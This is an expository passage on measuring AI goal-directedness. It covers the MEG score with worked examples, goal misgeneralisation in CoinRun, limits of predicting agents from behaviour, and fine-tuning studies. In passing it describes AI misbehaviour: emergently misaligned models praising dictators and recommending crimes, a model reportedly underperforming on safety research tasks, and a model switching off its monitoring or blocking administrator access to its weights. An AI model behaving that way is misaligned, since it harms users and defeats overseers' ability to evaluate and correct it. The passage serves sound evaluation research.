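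The result also depends on what the observer counts as an agent. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the agent hypothesis had a misfit of 92.1, worse than the device hypothesis at 64.5. When they allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent hypothesis's misfit fell to 30.3, making it clearly the better fit.

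The result also depends on the range of devices considered. If it includes every possible computer program, some of those programs contain a planner that pursues goals, so the device hypothesis can never do worse than the agent hypothesis by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether tests of this kind can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, because the same system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

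### Calculating MEG

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a goal by how much better than chance it predicts a policy, rather than dividing systems into agents and devices. They call this score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

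The evaluator first chooses the variables. The mouse's movement is the decision, and whether the mouse gets the cheese is the outcome. A causal model, a diagram of what affects what, shows that the cheese's position affects the movement and that both affect the outcome. The candidate goal is a utility function over the outcome, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

Next, the evaluator works out what a mouse with this goal would do. Such a mouse may not always reach the cheese, so for each level of expected utility that a mouse could achieve, the evaluator finds the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. Randomness is measured by entropy, which is highest when every option is equally likely. Maximising entropy avoids adding assumptions that the goal does not support. For example, a mouse could succeed 80 per cent of the time overall by always reaching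 the cheese on the left and reaching it 60 per cent of the time on the right. Wanting cheese gives no reason to expect this difference, and the most random policy with the same average success goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 on both sides.

For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

> πᵦ(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · *U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β · *U*(*d*′, *s*))

*U*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of choosing *d* in situation *s*, and the sum runs over all available choices *d*′. When the rationality parameter β is zero, the choice is random. As β rises, the best option becomes more likely, and when β is negative, the worst option is the most likely.

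The evaluator then finds the value of β that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour. With utilities of +1 and −1, the formula gives a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) for moving towards the cheese. This equals 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The policy's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The paper labels the policy 0.8, but that is its probability of success.

To measure how well the policy predicts the mouse, the evaluator takes the logarithm of the probability it gives to each move and averages over what the mouse does:

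> 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50

Finally, the evaluator subtracts the score for pure chance, which is log ½ = −0.69 because each direction gets a probability of one half. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A perfect mouse scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats.

The same calculation for other mice gives these results:

| Probability of going to the cheese | Expected utility | β | MEG in nats |
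|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

For a policy π with any number of decisions, the general definition is:

> MEG(π) = the maximum over *q* of E Σ ( log *q*(*D* | *O*) − log(1/*n*) )

*q* can be any of the most random policies for the goal. The sum runs over the decisions, *D* is what the system chooses, *O* is what it observes before choosing, and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

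MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If an observer fixes β in advance, each run of the mouse with a score of 0.19 multiplies the odds in favour of the goal-directed policy by about 1.2 on average, and ten runs multiply them by about 7. Ten runs of the perfect mouse multiply them by 1,024. The mouse that never misses on the left also scores 0.19, because the desire for cheese does not predict the extra regularity in its behaviour.

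Longer tasks require an algorithm. It starts at the last decision and works backwards, valuing each move partly by the moves likely to follow it. It then compares the average utility of the real policy with that of the model policy, raising β if the real policy does better and lowering β if it does worse, until the two averages match. The evaluator doesn't need to draw a full causal diagram, but must be able to run different policies in the system's environment and record the outcomes.

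Sometimes an evaluator suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know exactly what it is. For instance, a content recommender may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown direction. The evaluator can then name the outcome, here the users' preferences, and search for the utility function over it that gives the highest score.

### Properties of the score

Doubling every utility does not change the score, because the best-fitting β halves and the model policy stays the same. MEG adapts an earlier method for inferring goals from behaviour, in which β is fixed. With that method, doubling the utilities raises the average log probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, although neither the mouse nor its goal has changed.

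The score ranges from zero to the sum of log *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each decision. A completely random policy scores zero, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy for the goal. One choice among four moves can add at most 1.39 nats, while twenty such choices can add up to 27.7. A higher score on a longer task therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the system is more strongly directed at its goal.

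A system also scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. For example, a chatbot that always predicts tomorrow's weather correctly scores zero for the goal of making it rain.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through some earlier one, the highest score for any goal about the earlier outcome is at least as high as for any goal about the later outcome. For example, if an agent can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, and it appears to have a goal about next week, it must also appear to have one about tomorrow. An evaluator can therefore look for early signs of a long-term plan, provided that they record everything through which the plan would have to work.

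### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff that runs along the top row. On 30 per cent of moves, wind blows it one square further up than its move would have taken it. The agent gains 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

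In one experiment, researchers made agents depart from the best move between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. As the rate rose, MEG for the real reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero. When the researchers used a small neural network to search for the best-scoring goal, MEG fell from 26.1 to about 0.1. At the highest error rates, no goal about the agent's position predicted its moves much better than chance.

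The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low, since a perfect policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 in the other experiment. One likely reason is that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones under the MEG model, whereas these agents chose their mistakes without regard to severity. Arghal and colleagues list a wrong model of how an agent behaves among the weaknesses of behavioural measures. An agent that pursues its goal steadily but occasionally does something disastrous might score poorly for this reason.

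In the other experiment, the agents were perfect, and the researchers made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to as many as four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the best goal the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward roughly halved, with a small rise at the end. When more policies do well by accident, doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its path better than the real reward did. The search can miss the best goal, so its result is only a lower bound. With a single goal square, it found a goal that scored lower than the real reward.

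### What the score misses

A deterministic system gets the highest possible score if the evaluator allows goals about the system's own actions. Suppose a language model always gives the same reply to a given prompt. A utility function that assigns 1 to those replies and 0 to all others predicts the model perfectly, much as a desire to stay put predicts a lectern. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. A useful measurement has to consider outcomes beyond the text, such as the state of a computer's files or what the user does next.

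For the chatbot that may be trying to prolong conversations, the evaluator could treat the decision as whether a reply ends with a question, and the outcome as whether the user writes again. If questions make another message more likely and the chatbot asks one 80 per cent of the time, its score is 0.19 per reply, the same as the mouse's. The size of the effect makes no difference here, because even if a question hardly changes what the user does, a larger β makes up for it. A chatbot that asks questions only out of politeness would get the same score.

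The evaluator can deal with this by including users who leave when the chatbot asks them questions. If questions make half the users leave sooner and the other half stay longer, with equally strong effects, a chatbot that keeps asking everyone at the same rate scores zero for prolonging conversations, while one that adapts to each user scores well. This test resembles Nagel's advice to look for the same outcome reached by different routes, but it produces a numerical score.

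A system may also aim at something that nobody thought to record. It can then score low on the recorded outcomes, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean the system isn't goal-directed. For a model that follows instructions, the evaluator should include the instruction among the outcome variables. Otherwise, a model that reliably does whatever users ask may seem to have no consistent aim.

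Opposite aims get the same score. In the table of mice, a mouse that always flees from cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. Likewise, an agent that always deletes a user's backups could have the same score as one that always protects them. The evaluator should therefore report whether β is positive or negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention the alternative of making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that does this and also takes the agent's abilities into account.

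A MEG score describes a system's behaviour in the situations tested, and the same system can have a different score in others.

### Four objections from the mouse's maze

Rajcic and Søgaard make several changes to the mouse's maze to show that behavioural measures, and MEG in particular, give the wrong results. They argue that any agent will count as seeking cheese in the maze without cheese. But if no move can produce cheese, all policies have the same expected utility, so the model contains only the most random policy and MEG is zero. They accept this in a footnote, but point out that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all behaviours are equally directed at cheese. This is true, but only because no behaviour in that maze provides any evidence of the goal.

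A mouse that searches every corner of the empty maze for cheese also scores zero, although an interpreter would naturally say that it wants cheese and wrongly believes there is some. The MEG calculation uses the real chances of success, so the model mouse cannot be mistaken about them unless the evaluator builds the mistake into the causal model. The formula therefore leaves out the part of Dennett's procedure that helped with Scheffler's cat. Orseau and colleagues do allow for an agent with an imperfect picture of its environment.

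In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether MEG avoids calling this goal-directed depends on what it means to affect the outcome. The proof that the score is zero without causal influence settles this, because it uses only the fact that all policies have the same expected utility. If the mouse is equally certain to end up in the hole either way, it scores zero for that goal, even if the diagram has an arrow from its movement to where it ends up. An evaluator who gave higher utility to a quick arrival could get a positive score, but that would be a different goal.

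Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. They even ask whether a mouse that wants cheese would be satisfied with legal rights to it. If every test offers cheddar on one side and nothing on the other, the goals "cheddar" and "any cheese" get identical scores. An evaluator can separate them by offering brie on one side and nothing on the other. A mouse that wants any cheese should go to the brie, while a mouse that wants only cheddar should have no preference. If the choice is between brie and cheddar, the first mouse should have no preference and the second should go to the cheddar.

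Even when the scores differ, the highest-scoring goal may be too narrow. In CliffWorld, the researchers knew which reward the agent's policy was best for, but with four goal squares, a narrower goal scored almost twice as high as that reward. To find out whether the agent would go to the other squares, they would have had to block the nearest ones. This is a good reason not to treat the best-scoring goal as the system's real goal.

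In the last maze, two mice choose their moves at the same time. Each can observe the other's decision, so each decision affects the other. This creates a loop in the causal diagram, and MEG applies only to diagrams without loops. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the usual alternative, game theory, requires calculations that grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A mouse may also move away from the cheese as a bluff, which an observer can recognise only by knowing how the other mouse will respond.

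Despite this objection, evaluators can still use MEG in some settings with two agents. If the second mouse follows a fixed policy and responds only to earlier moves, the evaluator can treat it as part of the environment, which removes the loop. A bluff that works will then raise the first mouse's expected utility and count as evidence that it wants the cheese. The evaluator needs to know how the second mouse would respond to moves that the first never made, but doesn't need to calculate the best strategy for both. When a chatbot is talking to a person, the person's responses to such moves are hard to learn, and the score may change if the person learns from experience.

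### Whether the measurement is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They argue that interpretationists allow several equally good interpretations of the same system, so a score can measure only how well the system fits a particular model of it. They still accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) defends the related view that whether a system counts as an agent depends on arbitrary choices, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its environment.

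A measurement can depend on a choice and still be objective. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it against the train or the ground, but once we have chosen, anyone who measures it correctly will get the same answer. Similarly, evaluators who agree on the mouse's decision, the outcome, the utility function and the environment will all get 0.19, whatever they expected to find. The probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate is more subjective, because it also depends on how likely the observer thought each hypothesis was beforehand.

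Better methods can also remove some of the arbitrary choices. MacDermott and colleagues criticise an earlier method for finding agents in causal diagrams because it finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse but none in another that represents essentially the same situation. MEG is the same for both diagrams.

Evaluators still have to choose which outcome to measure, but they often have a good reason for their choice. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that tries to block "sudo" access, which would let someone take administrator-level control of the server that holds its weights. A developer who worries about this has a reason to measure that outcome rather than another, but the worry doesn't determine the result.

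Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score does not belong to the system alone, and one of Dennett's examples shows why this matters. Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and over the long run they predict her behaviour equally well, each treating his failed predictions as noise. But Brown predicts that she will take her own life, and Jones does not. Dennett holds that even if Brown is right about this, his interpretation need not be the true one, because there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs and desires she really had. A powers theorist would reply that Ella either was or was not disposed to take her own life, however well both men had predicted her other behaviour.

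An evaluator can face the same situation whatever their view of that dispute. Two goals may score equally well over thousands of ordinary decisions but predict different behaviour on the one occasion when a model could switch off its own monitoring. MEG averages over what the system usually encounters, so such an occasion hardly affects it. The evaluator has to identify the decisions for which the two goals predict different behaviour and test those separately.

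## What behaviour in training shows about behaviour elsewhere

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places within their agent's reach to test whether it was after the coin or the right-hand end of the level. The agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

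They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but earns little reward, because it seems to be pursuing something else. To distinguish this from incompetence, they used Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. In a small grid, a policy that headed for its goal's former location had a 99.99 per cent probability of being an agent, compared with about 7 per cent for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started from a new square.

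The success rate alone would have hidden the problem by suggesting that the agent had a moderate interest in coins. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because a coin often lies on the way to the end. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

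More varied training made the agent go for the coin. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels was enough to improve the results greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent later found them anywhere in the test levels.

### Two goals with the same score

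A smaller version of the experiment shows what happens to MEG, the score for how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor and goes right with probability 0.95. The coin is always on the right. One candidate goal gives the agent +1 for reaching the right-hand end and −1 otherwise, and the other gives it +1 for reaching the coin and −1 otherwise. Since the coin is at the right-hand end, both goals predict the same moves and get the same score:

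> 0.95 · log 0.95 + 0.05 · log 0.05 − log ½ = −0.20 + 0.69 = 0.49 nats

Now suppose the coin is equally likely to be at either end, and the agent still goes right with probability 0.95. The goal "right-hand end" predicts its moves as well as before, but the goal "coin" does no better than chance, because the agent now reaches the coin only half the time.

| Where the coin is | Score for "right-hand end" | Score for "coin" |
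|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Random in 2 per cent of runs | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Random in every run | 0.49 | 0 |

A single run with the coin on the left would be strong evidence of which of the two goals an agent has. If agents with either goal pursue it 95 per cent of the time, an agent that wants the right-hand end is 19 times as likely to go right in that run as one that wants the coin. The middle row of the table shows how easily an average can hide such a run.

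Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have long known about this problem. Langosco and colleagues describe a distinction that Amin and Singh drew in 2016. Some reward functions are impossible to tell apart because they differ only in ways that don't affect what the agent will do, as when one is double the other. Others make the same behaviour best in every situation observed so far but different behaviour best elsewhere, so only new situations can distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training an agent in an ambiguous environment may result in goal misgeneralisation.

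### Whether the agent already had the goal

A behavioural theorist who counts only actual behaviour has to say that, before the coin moved, there was no fact about which goal the agent had, because both goals fitted every run equally well. A behavioural theorist who also counts possible behaviour can say that the agent was already going for the right-hand end, since it would have gone right if the coin had been on the left. A powers theorist can agree but reverses the explanation, saying that the agent would have gone right because it already had a tendency to do so.

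For this agent, the dispute makes no difference to testing. Its weights were fixed, so anyone with a copy could have moved the coin a day earlier and got the same result. The dispute would matter more if the test itself might change the system.

Both theorists may also have described the goal too precisely. To test whether their agent was aiming for the wall at the end of each level or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Training had also produced a critic, a second component that estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts of the system had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, although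 they were trained together.

A powers theorist could conclude that the agent had only a tendency to move right, and that neither the coin nor the right-hand end was its goal. A trained network may have none of the goals its observers have thought of.

### Changing what actions do

MacDermott and colleagues admit that MEG handles distribution shift poorly. It measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations a system reaches, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores. For example, suppose a building has two rooms, each with a coin equally far from the entrance. Two agents follow the same policy inside the rooms, going straight to the coin in the left room and wandering at random in the right one. They differ only at the entrance, where one always turns left and the other always turns right. The agent that turns left gets a high score for wanting coins, and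 the other gets zero. If someone blocked the left door, the first agent would score zero too.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest looking for "true" goals, which would keep predicting a system's behaviour when an experimenter intervenes. A spurious goal would predict well only in the original situations. They take the idea from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts something as an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects.

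In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse chooses to go right. It may want the cheese, or it may always go right. To find out, an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to the left, it was going right because of the cheese. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent.

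Once training ends, a policy no longer changes, so it usually cannot learn that its actions have new effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that, by this test, a policy from reinforcement learning is generally not an agent by itself, though the policy together with its training process is. In the coin experiment, if the coin had been on the left throughout training, the process would presumably have produced a policy that went left. This suggests that the training process was directed at the coin even though the policy it produced was not.

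They treat thermostats in the same way. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat's designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the change, so on this view it counts as an agent only together with them. System-property theorists would reject this, since a thermostat is one of their standard examples of an agent and their account does not include its designers.

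Language models may do better on this test than other systems with fixed weights, because an evaluator can tell them about a change. One example is the chatbot that seems to be prolonging conversations. The evaluator could tell it that users of this service leave when it asks them questions. If it wants longer conversations and believes the message, it should stop asking. If it keeps asking, it may be following a habit, or it may not have understood. The message could also act as a fink by changing the chatbot's goal.

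### What behaviour can rule out

An evaluator may need to predict what a system will do in a new situation before anyone can test it there. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much the system's past behaviour can show about what it will do, even if the evaluator already knows its goal.

They assume that the system chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, which represents its beliefs about what causes what. They call the system grounded in an environment if these beliefs are correct about the effects of every decision it could take there. In symbols, P̂_*d*(*V*) = P_*d*(*V*) for every decision *d*, where *V* is the set of all variables in the environment, P_*d* gives their real probabilities when the system takes decision *d*, and P̂_*d* gives the probabilities the system believes they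 have.

Someone then changes the environment by fixing a variable *Z* at some value *z*. The system is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision because that decision would be worse than an alternative on every world model that fits the data. The system is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability. Let *Y* be the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system has no further information about the case in front of it, an observer can rule out decision *d*\* if and only if some other decision *d* satisfies:

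> E_*d*[*Y* | *z*] · P_*d*(*z*) > E_*d*\*[*Y* | *z*] · P_*d*\*(*z*) + 1 − P_*d*\*(*z*)

E_*d*[*Y* | *z*] is the average utility of decision *d* in the cases where *Z* already had the value *z*. An observer cannot tell from the data how the remaining cases would turn out if someone forced *Z* to that value. The left-hand side assumes they would have the worst possible utility, 0, under *d*, and the right-hand side assumes they would have the best, 1, under *d*\*. The observer can rule out *d*\* only if *d* still has the higher average utility under these assumptions. If no pair of decisions meets this condition, then for any pair there are two world models that fit all the data and rank the two decisions differently. The full theorem also covers systems that know something more about the case, such as a patient's age.

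#### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease. Its goal is for patients to be well. Blood pressure, which has two levels, also affects the outcome. There are five equally common types of patient, two of which have blood pressure at level 1. The system is competent, so it knows how often each treatment works at each level.

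The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues build two world models that make the same predictions for the original patients but different predictions for the new ones.

| | Well on treatment 0 | Well on treatment 1 | Advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% | 0.2 |
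| Blood pressure fixed, Model A | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed, Model B | 80% | 40% | −0.4 |

A system with Model A will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and a system with Model B will choose treatment 0. An observer could not have distinguished the two systems by their previous behaviour, because both had the same beliefs about the original patients and wanted the same result.

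The data still limit how well each treatment could work. Two types of patient, making up 40 per cent of the total, already had blood pressure at level 1. All of them get well on treatment 1, and half get well on treatment 0. Treatment 1 must therefore work for between 40 and 100 per cent of the new patients, and treatment 0 for between 20 and 80 per cent. The advantage of treatment 1 is between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It could be positive or negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

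If more of the original patients had had blood pressure at level 1, the range would have been narrower. If the success rates in that group stayed the same, the observer could rule out treatment 0 once the group made up more than two thirds of all patients. Behaviour in training is most informative about later situations that were common in training. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the system's past behaviour rules out nothing if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what.

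#### Assumptions that a language model may break

A language model may not satisfy the conditions behind these results, one of which is competence. A grounded system has correct beliefs about the effects of every decision, including those it rarely takes. A model that learned mainly from text could easily be wrong about what its actions will do in an unfamiliar company's computer system. Bellot and colleagues show that small errors are tolerable. If the medical system's beliefs can be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88.

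The theorem also requires that the system always choose the option it ranks highest. Bellot and colleagues can relax this condition too, by supposing that the system reliably prefers one option only if it is better by some margin. But a chatbot whose choice changes with the wording of a question may not have a stable ranking of options, in which case the theorem does not apply.

The most doubtful condition is that the observer knows the system's utility function. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that a system may have learned a goal that matches the training objective in training but not elsewhere. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system with its own notion of health. If at least 90 per cent of the patients who are actually healthy also count as healthy by that notion, treatment 1's advantage lies between −0.64 and 0.82, a range that already allows for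 the two notions to diverge among the new patients. If nothing is known about how the notions are related, the range is −1 to 1, which covers every possible value. An evaluator of a language model would first have to find out how closely its goal matches the intended one, which is usually what they are trying to discover.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests but learned to collect keys, and it kept collecting them when it had more than it could use. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is sceptical of alarming conclusions drawn from such cases. It argues that the known examples are mild, that many depend on very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. That is a fair point about how bad the examples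 are, but a model can know what its developers want and still do something else. Researchers have also since found a strange failure of generalisation in large language models.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20 per cent of answers as misaligned on 8 questions they had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Training on secure code did not cause the misalignment,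 as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes.

This resembles the coin experiment, because the goals "write insecure code" and "harm people" lead to much the same answers on coding tasks and can be told apart only by other questions. But neither goal predicts the fine-tuned model's answers very well. A model with the goal of only writing insecure code would answer questions about dictators as before, and a model with the goal of harming people would presumably give harmful answers more than 6 or 20 per cent of the time. The low rate also affects the MEG score. If we treat each answer as a choice between misaligned and aligned, a model that gives misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time scores 0.19 nats with a negative β, like the mouse that usually avoids the cheese. That score would be evidence that the model avoids misaligned answers. Developers are worried about the increase compared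 with the original model, which a comparison with chance doesn't measure.

#### Replications

Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it with reinforcement learning and in models without safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made answers less aligned in all four model families tested (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5).

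Training on harmless data can also produce misaligned answers. *Position* (2026) describes models trained on unusual aesthetic tastes, which gave misaligned answers in 5.88 per cent of their coherent replies, and models trained on a liking for toilet humour, which did so in 4.52 per cent. If harmless tastes have this effect, the model can't simply be learning from bad examples that it ought to do harm.

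The size of the effect also depends on details. In Nadaf's own runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time. Training on the educational version, which Betley and colleagues had relied on as a control, led to them 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, so the control failed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping training early prevented the effect for insecure code but not for bad medical advice.

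#### One character or many habits

One explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a villainous character that the network had already learned to imitate. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four other models and linked them to web texts about villains and domination.

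Nadaf's results suggest that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He found a small set of directions in the internal activity of a model that had not been fine-tuned. Blocking them throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes the misbehaviour spread. A powers theorist could still say that the original model had an iterated power to be malicious, since it could easily acquire the tendency.

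*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea of a general evil character. The researchers measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representations. The closer a question was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instructed models to be evil, they found no consistent relationship. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content roughly halved the effect of training.

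The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer of each network. Their results still make it harder to explain the misbehaviour by a single goal of doing harm, which would not obviously fade as questions became less like the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also makes that explanation harder to sustain, because it found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in markedly different ways. But the two explanations can be combined, since a network may imitate a villain more readily when a question resembles the examples that taught it to.

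### Whether a goal could have predicted it

Li and colleagues write that Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Anyone who had attributed to GPT-4o the goal of being helpful and harmless would have had no reason to expect it. Fine-tuning changes the weights and arguably produces a different system, so this is not quite a failed prediction about GPT-4o. But developers often fine-tune models, and they want to know whether what they have learned about a model will still hold afterwards.

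In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone can predict such changes from the training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to check for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. A forecaster estimated how likely a given dataset was to make a given model clearly worse in a given way. The score was how often the forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the model did get clearly worse than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

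Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked for a forecast, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448. Chen and colleagues' best method scored 0.801, and it relied almost entirely on an AI system's assessment of how strongly the dataset encouraged misbehaviour of any kind. Predictions based only on how often a model chose the bad answers before fine-tuning scored 0.410, worse than a coin toss. An observer could therefore have predicted the results fairly well from the training data, but not from careful measurements of the model's existing tendencies. These results cover only small datasets of 1,000 examples and answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation.

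Training history also matters when a developer tries to repair a model. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an incomplete repair. After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, the researchers trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but when they added a system prompt about coding, it gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers to two of them. The repaired model would have seemed harmless on the standard test alone, but knowing that it had once trained on insecure code would have given a tester a reason to try the coding prompt.

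## Measuring dispositions apart from abilities

Suppose a developer asks an agent to check a program for security flaws, and it reports none, although a skilled reviewer would have found several. The agent may be unable to find them. It may be able to find them but stop after a quick look because it has no goal of doing the job well. Or it may have both the goal and the ability, but something masks them, such as a trained reluctance to discuss ways of attacking software. The agent would also report no flaws if its internal representation of the program were mistaken, but an evaluator would have to look inside the model to discover that.

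Evaluators distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do when it tries, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do in given circumstances. A score on a single task mixes the two, and so does MEG. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time has a MEG score of 0.19 whether it has poor eyesight or doesn't much care for cheese. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that one of OpenAI's models underperformed on some safety research tasks, so a model that fails a task may still be able to do it.

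The developer can learn more by changing the task. If the agent finds the flaws when it sees one short function at a time, it had at least part of the ability. If it finds them when asked to be thorough, it probably wasn't trying hard before. If it finds them once the developer explains that the report is for repairs, the reluctance was probably a mask. None of these tests is conclusive, because each change might also make the task easier.

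### Comparing a model with its own abilities

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

> GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π\*] − E[R_π₀])

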